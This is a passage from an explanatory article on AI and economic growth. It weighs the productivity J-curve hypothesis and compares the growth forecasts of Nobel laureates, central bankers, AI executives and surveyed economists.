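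In the second year the five go back to claims, and the new process lets everyone handle 8% more, so output rises to £10.8 million. Measured productivity rises by almost 14%, although the true improvement is 8%. The statistics therefore understate the gain at first and then overstate it.

If the redesign fails, output simply returns to £10 million in the second year. The first year looks exactly the same in both cases.

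The J-curve can hide gains across a whole economy only if firms make large investments that go uncounted. For the figures to understate growth by half a percentage point in one year, American firms would have to increase their unrecorded investment by 0.5% of GDP, or about $155 billion. They would have to add the same amount again to hide another half point the next year, because steady spending on reorganisation lowers the level of measured output but not its growth. These sums are not absurd beside the $840 billion a year going into data centres, but they would mean that a great many people were redesigning their firms' work.

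There is not much evidence so far that a wave of investment in reorganising work around AI is hiding productivity gains. Brynjolfsson describes only "a small cohort of power users" who have automated whole processes, and The Economist concludes that reorganisation has barely begun. If so, firms have mostly not yet done the work that would produce the gains. The gains could still come, but later than in Brynjolfsson's account, in which the investment phase is already ending. American productivity has also grown faster since generative AI arrived than it did before, so anyone who applies the J-curve to the United States has to argue that it would have grown faster still without that investment.

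Better data could distinguish delayed gains from no gains. The most useful records would follow the same firms for several years and include the staff time spent on training, preparing data and redesigning work. If the J-curve is real, firms that reorganised in 2023 or 2024 should by now be pulling ahead of similar firms that did not, while those that started in 2026 should be temporarily falling behind. If AI brings no gains, the early starters will have spent money on reorganising without becoming more productive. Comparing firms only by whether they bought AI tools would miss this difference, because the theory is about reorganisation.

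New international accounting standards will require countries to record more of this investment, including data and AI. The OECD does not expect enough countries to publish these figures to allow a broad comparison before the early 2030s.

Investors' expectations offer an earlier but rougher test. A firm that is building something valuable should have rising profit forecasts even while its current profits suffer. Ma reports that in February 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found no sign of AI in the earnings forecasts of large American companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. That counts somewhat against the J-curve, although competition might pass the gains on to customers instead of shareholders. Slok himself left open whether AI has a J-curve effect.

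## Do other Nobel laureates and policymakers agree?

Few laureates share Pissarides's view in full. Among the economics laureates who spoke about AI in 2025 and 2026, Daron Acemoglu expects very little growth from current AI, while Philippe Aghion expects at least as much growth as computers brought. Most of the others gave no figure. One week after the Newcastle lecture, sixteen Nobel laureates, including Pissarides, warned that AI could transform the economy much faster than the Industrial Revolution did.

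### Acemoglu blames the direction of AI

In June 2026, Lichtenberg reported, Acemoglu repeated his low forecast for total factor productivity. He equates it with 1% to 1.5% more GDP over ten years, which is at most 0.15 percentage points a year. Acemoglu said that huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work as well as a person. He doubts that AGI is near because, he says, today's models can't judge the mood of a room or connect distant subjects, and they fail where human judgement matters most.

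Acemoglu also thinks developers are trying to build the wrong thing. Automation brings large gains only if the machine is much cheaper or better than the worker. If AI takes over tasks that make up 10% of all costs and does them 5% more cheaply, total costs fall by only 0.5%. He would prefer AI that lets people do things they couldn't do before, such as a tool that reliably picks out the best research in a field and lets the user question it. He compares this to podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news.

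Acemoglu is in one respect more hopeful than Pissarides. His forecast is low partly because of choices that companies and governments could still change, whereas Pissarides told his audience that fast growth was over "whatever we do". But developers may have less control over the direction AI takes than Acemoglu supposes, because the firm that buys a language model decides whether to use it to replace translators or to help them.

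### Aghion expects more, on conditions

Aghion told the Brussels Economic Forum in 2026 that AI could add at least one percentage point a year to European growth for a decade, according to Digitalic's *Il Nobel Philippe Aghion*. He attributes 0.7 points to automation, a boost that ends after ten years, and the rest to new ideas. Most ideas recombine older ones, and AI can search through far more combinations than a researcher could in a career, so Aghion expects this part to be permanent. The article gives the permanent gain as 0.3 points in one sentence and 0.5 in another, which would make the total 1.0 or 1.2 points.

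Even 0.3 points of extra growth a year from new ideas would matter a great deal in the long run. Ten years of automation at 0.7 points a year would leave output about 7% higher. The gain from ideas would overtake that after about 23 years and reach 13% after forty. But it is less certain, because the article gives no derivation for it, while the 0.7 points match the calculation Aghion published with Simon Bunel.

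Aghion credits computers with about 0.8 percentage points a year during the American boom, so he expects AI to do slightly better. That contradicts what Pissarides told Bloomberg but not the Newcastle lecture, because an economy growing by 1% a year would reach only 2%. If the 0.7 is a TFP figure, as in the work with Bunel, the investment that follows could bring growth to about 2.5%, still short of America's post-war 2.8%.

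Aghion also attaches conditions. He says the American boom faded because the big technology platforms grew large enough to deter new competitors, while competition policy failed to adapt. He sees the same danger in AI, where three companies dominate cloud computing and one dominates the chips used for training. Europe has had a version of this problem for longer, since the firms that file the most patents there are the same as 25 years ago.

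Aghion warned in a London lecture in February that "AI has big growth potential, but institutions may not adapt", according to LSE's *Creative destruction, AI, and the European recovery* (2026). His remedies are stronger competition, better education and the Danish system of "flexicurity", which makes it fairly easy to dismiss workers. Those who lose their jobs receive 90% of their pay for two years, up to a limit, and the state retrains them, he explained in Avvenire's *Il Nobel per l'Economia, Aghion* (2026). In November he urged the European Union to loosen its restrictions on state aid and help new AI firms enter the market, according to Euronews' *Europe must embrace AI's 'creative destruction', Nobel economist says* (2026).

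Without such changes, his outlook for Europe is close to Pissarides's. In an interview carried by the Greek site Sofokleous10, he told fellow laureate Simon Johnson that the risk was a long period of stagnation or weak growth, not a great crisis. The two men mainly disagree about whether policy can prevent it.

Aghion is optimistic about jobs because, as he argued in Hospodářské noviny's *AI sice promění byznys i trh práce, do škol ale nesmí*, firms that adopt AI become more competitive, sell more and hire more people. He has cited French data in which employment rose in firms after they adopted tools such as ChatGPT. But growth in these firms doesn't show that total employment will rise. If an insurer that uses AI takes customers from one that doesn't, it will hire while its rival shrinks.

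### Laureates who gave no forecast

Joel Mokyr and Peter Howitt shared the 2025 prize with Aghion. "Machines don't replace us. They move us to more interesting, more challenging work", Mokyr said on the day of the award, according to NDTV's *Nobel Economist Warns Of AI Dangers*. He worries more about a shortage of workers as populations age than about unemployment caused by technology. Howitt was more concerned about jobs than Mokyr was, but neither gave a figure for growth.

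Mokyr's confidence depends on technology creating new tasks, which Acemoglu thinks today's AI mostly fails to do. Economic history supports Mokyr, since earlier technologies created a great deal of new work. It is less useful for predicting how long the change will take or who will lose in the meantime.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 chemistry prize, has made the boldest forecast of any laureate. He said in April 2026 that artificial general intelligence would be like "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed" and could arrive within five years, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*. He knows the technology far better than the economists do, but he also sells it, and his prize gives him no special authority on growth.

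### The statement of 13 July 2026

On 7 July an Israeli headline presented Pissarides's doubts as a warning from several laureates. Six days later, more than 200 economists and AI researchers did issue a joint warning, but they expected AI's effects could be far larger than he did. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement, *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). The signatories wrote that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, which could bring a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame", with large-scale job losses or major gains in living standards.

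Pissarides signed it, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see* and HR Executive's *Top economists, Nobel laureates issue urgent AI warning for employers*. So did Acemoglu, Johnson, Paul Krugman, Joseph Stiglitz, Michael Spence and Ben Bernanke, all economics laureates. Hassabis did not. Silicon Canals and the other outlets name only some of the signatories. Aghion is not among those named, but he may have signed too.

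The signatures are weak evidence of how much growth these people expect. The organisers won broad support by keeping the text "tight and vague", according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Every prediction in the text contains "may" or "could", so someone who gives a transformation a 5% chance could sign in good faith. Spence said he signed because the size and timing of the effects were so uncertain. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution drew the opposite lesson from that uncertainty, objecting that policymakers were being told to act "before they have any idea what they're doing".

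Acemoglu's signature fits his forecast. He fears roughly the outcome in the example above, where machines take over a tenth of the work and add almost nothing to output. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, Acemoglu still doubts that AI will advance as quickly as its promoters claim, but recent progress has made him more worried about near-term disruption.

Pissarides's signature is harder to explain. It is consistent with his hedged interview with Bloomberg, but not with his Newcastle lecture. If AI doubled output per hour in twenty years, output per hour would grow by an average of 3.5% a year, faster than in the computer boom. Someone certain that fast growth was over "whatever we do" could hardly sign a text that treats major gains in living standards, on a scale beyond the Industrial Revolution, as a real possibility. He probably meant the sentence less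 absolutely than it sounds, so the interview is probably the better guide to his view.

| Laureate | Expected effect on growth | Period | Reason given | Signed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pissarides | Some gain, smaller than the computer boom | None given | Many jobs are out of AI's reach | Yes |
| Acemoglu | GDP 1–1.5% higher in total | Ten years | Few tasks are profitable to automate, and AI aims to replace people | Yes |
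| Aghion | At least 1 point a year, then at least 0.3 | Ten years, then permanently | Cheaper production and more new ideas, if competition allows | Not known |
| Mokyr | No figure | None given | Technology creates new tasks | Not known |
| Howitt | No figure | None given | Concern about jobs | Not known |
| Spence | No figure | None given | Size and timing are too uncertain | Yes |
| Hassabis (chemistry) | "10 times the industrial revolution" | Could begin within five years | Artificial general intelligence | No |

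### Bailey, Huang and Altman

Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, recently warned that AI would take time to show up in the growth figures, according to translations of Bloomberg's story on the Greek site Flash and the Bulgarian site Investor.bg. He did not say how large the gains would be or when they would arrive. Some versions of the story presented his hopeful remark as a clash with Pissarides, but both men accept that the gains are not yet visible and differ only about what will follow. Bailey's caution about timing matters because a central bank that counted on faster growth too early could set interest rates too low and cause inflation.

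Bloomberg did not specify which of Jensen Huang's and Sam Altman's claims about jobs Pissarides had in mind. Altman had predicted that whole classes of jobs would disappear. But The Decoder reports that on the weekend before the July statement, he said he was "pretty sure" AI had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed. This doesn't contradict his prediction, which was about the future, but it is much closer to Pissarides's view.

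Huang's position may also be closer to his than the story suggests. In June 2026, Fortune reported Huang's prediction that the new economy would need hundreds of thousands of electricians and plumbers. Those jobs are hard for AI to do, like the nursing and hospitality jobs in Bloomberg's story. Huang sells the chips that AI runs on and Altman sells AI services, so both have an interest in making large claims about the technology and in reassuring the public about its effects.

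### Where most economists stand

A survey by Karger and colleagues, described in InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026), is a better guide to what typical economists think than any list of famous names. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the team questioned academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, experienced forecasters and members of the public. The economists' median forecast was that American GDP would grow by 2.5% a year until 2030.

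They expected AI's effects to be slow even though, on average, they saw a 61% chance that by 2030 it would at least be independently doing tasks that take skilled people days. Their reasons were much the same as those Pissarides gave in Cyprus, and they also mentioned trade disputes, ageing and lower immigration.

Karger and colleagues then asked the economists to assume that AI would surpass people at most mental and physical work by 2030, with robots able to work in any home or factory. Under that assumption, the economists' median forecast for growth rose to 3.5% a year by 2050. They forecast that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62% to 55%, with AI causing roughly half of the drop.

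These GDP forecasts must be converted to growth in output per worker before they can be compared with Pissarides's claims. If the workforce grows by 0.3% a year, GDP growth of 2.5% means output per worker rises by about 2.2%, the same as recent growth in American output per hour. The typical economist thus expected productivity to keep growing at roughly its present pace, with no repeat of the computer boom.

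The 3.5% is a bigger change than it looks because participation also falls from 62% to 55% over 25 years, which by itself would shrink the workforce by about 0.5% a year. If the adult population grew by that much, the number of workers would stay constant and output per worker would rise by the full 3.5%. The typical economist therefore thinks very advanced AI would bring back fast productivity growth, though far below the 30% a year found in some models.

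The survey has weaknesses. Only 69 economists answered its questions on policy. The forecasting screen prominently displayed past growth rates, which may have pulled forecasts towards those rates. Respondents may have imagined different kinds of AI when they answered the question about rapid progress. The survey closed in February 2026, before the mathematical proofs and long software tasks that AI systems completed later that year.

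### What the disagreement is about

Some of the dispute is about definitions. If AI raised European growth from 1% to 2% a year, Aghion could call it a recovery and Pissarides could still say that fast growth had not returned. But definitions don't explain the gap between Aghion and Acemoglu. In annual terms, Aghion's estimate of one percentage point is seven to ten times Acemoglu's 0.10 to 0.15.

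They also look at different periods. Acemoglu's forecast covers only ten years, and most of the benefit Aghion expects from new ideas would come later. Bailey and Pissarides may disagree about little more than timing. The July signatories gave a ten-year timeframe for AI to become far more powerful but no date for the economic effects, so slow growth in 2030 would not prove them wrong.

Acemoglu and Hassabis disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu accepts that something close to artificial general intelligence could bring huge gains, so his low forecast would not apply if Hassabis is right about the technology. METR's results on long software tasks count against Acemoglu's scepticism about programming, but those tasks do not test whether a model can sense how people are feeling.

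The largest differences are over how the economy would respond to a given level of AI. Karger and colleagues found that these explain more of the disagreement about long-run growth than do differences over how fast AI will advance. For example, if two economists both see a 20% chance of rapid progress, but one expects it to bring growth of 3.5% and the other 10%, their overall forecasts differ by 1.3 percentage points. If they instead agree that growth would be 3.5% with rapid progress and 2.3% without it, but one puts its chance at 10% and the other at 50%, their forecasts differ by only about half a point.
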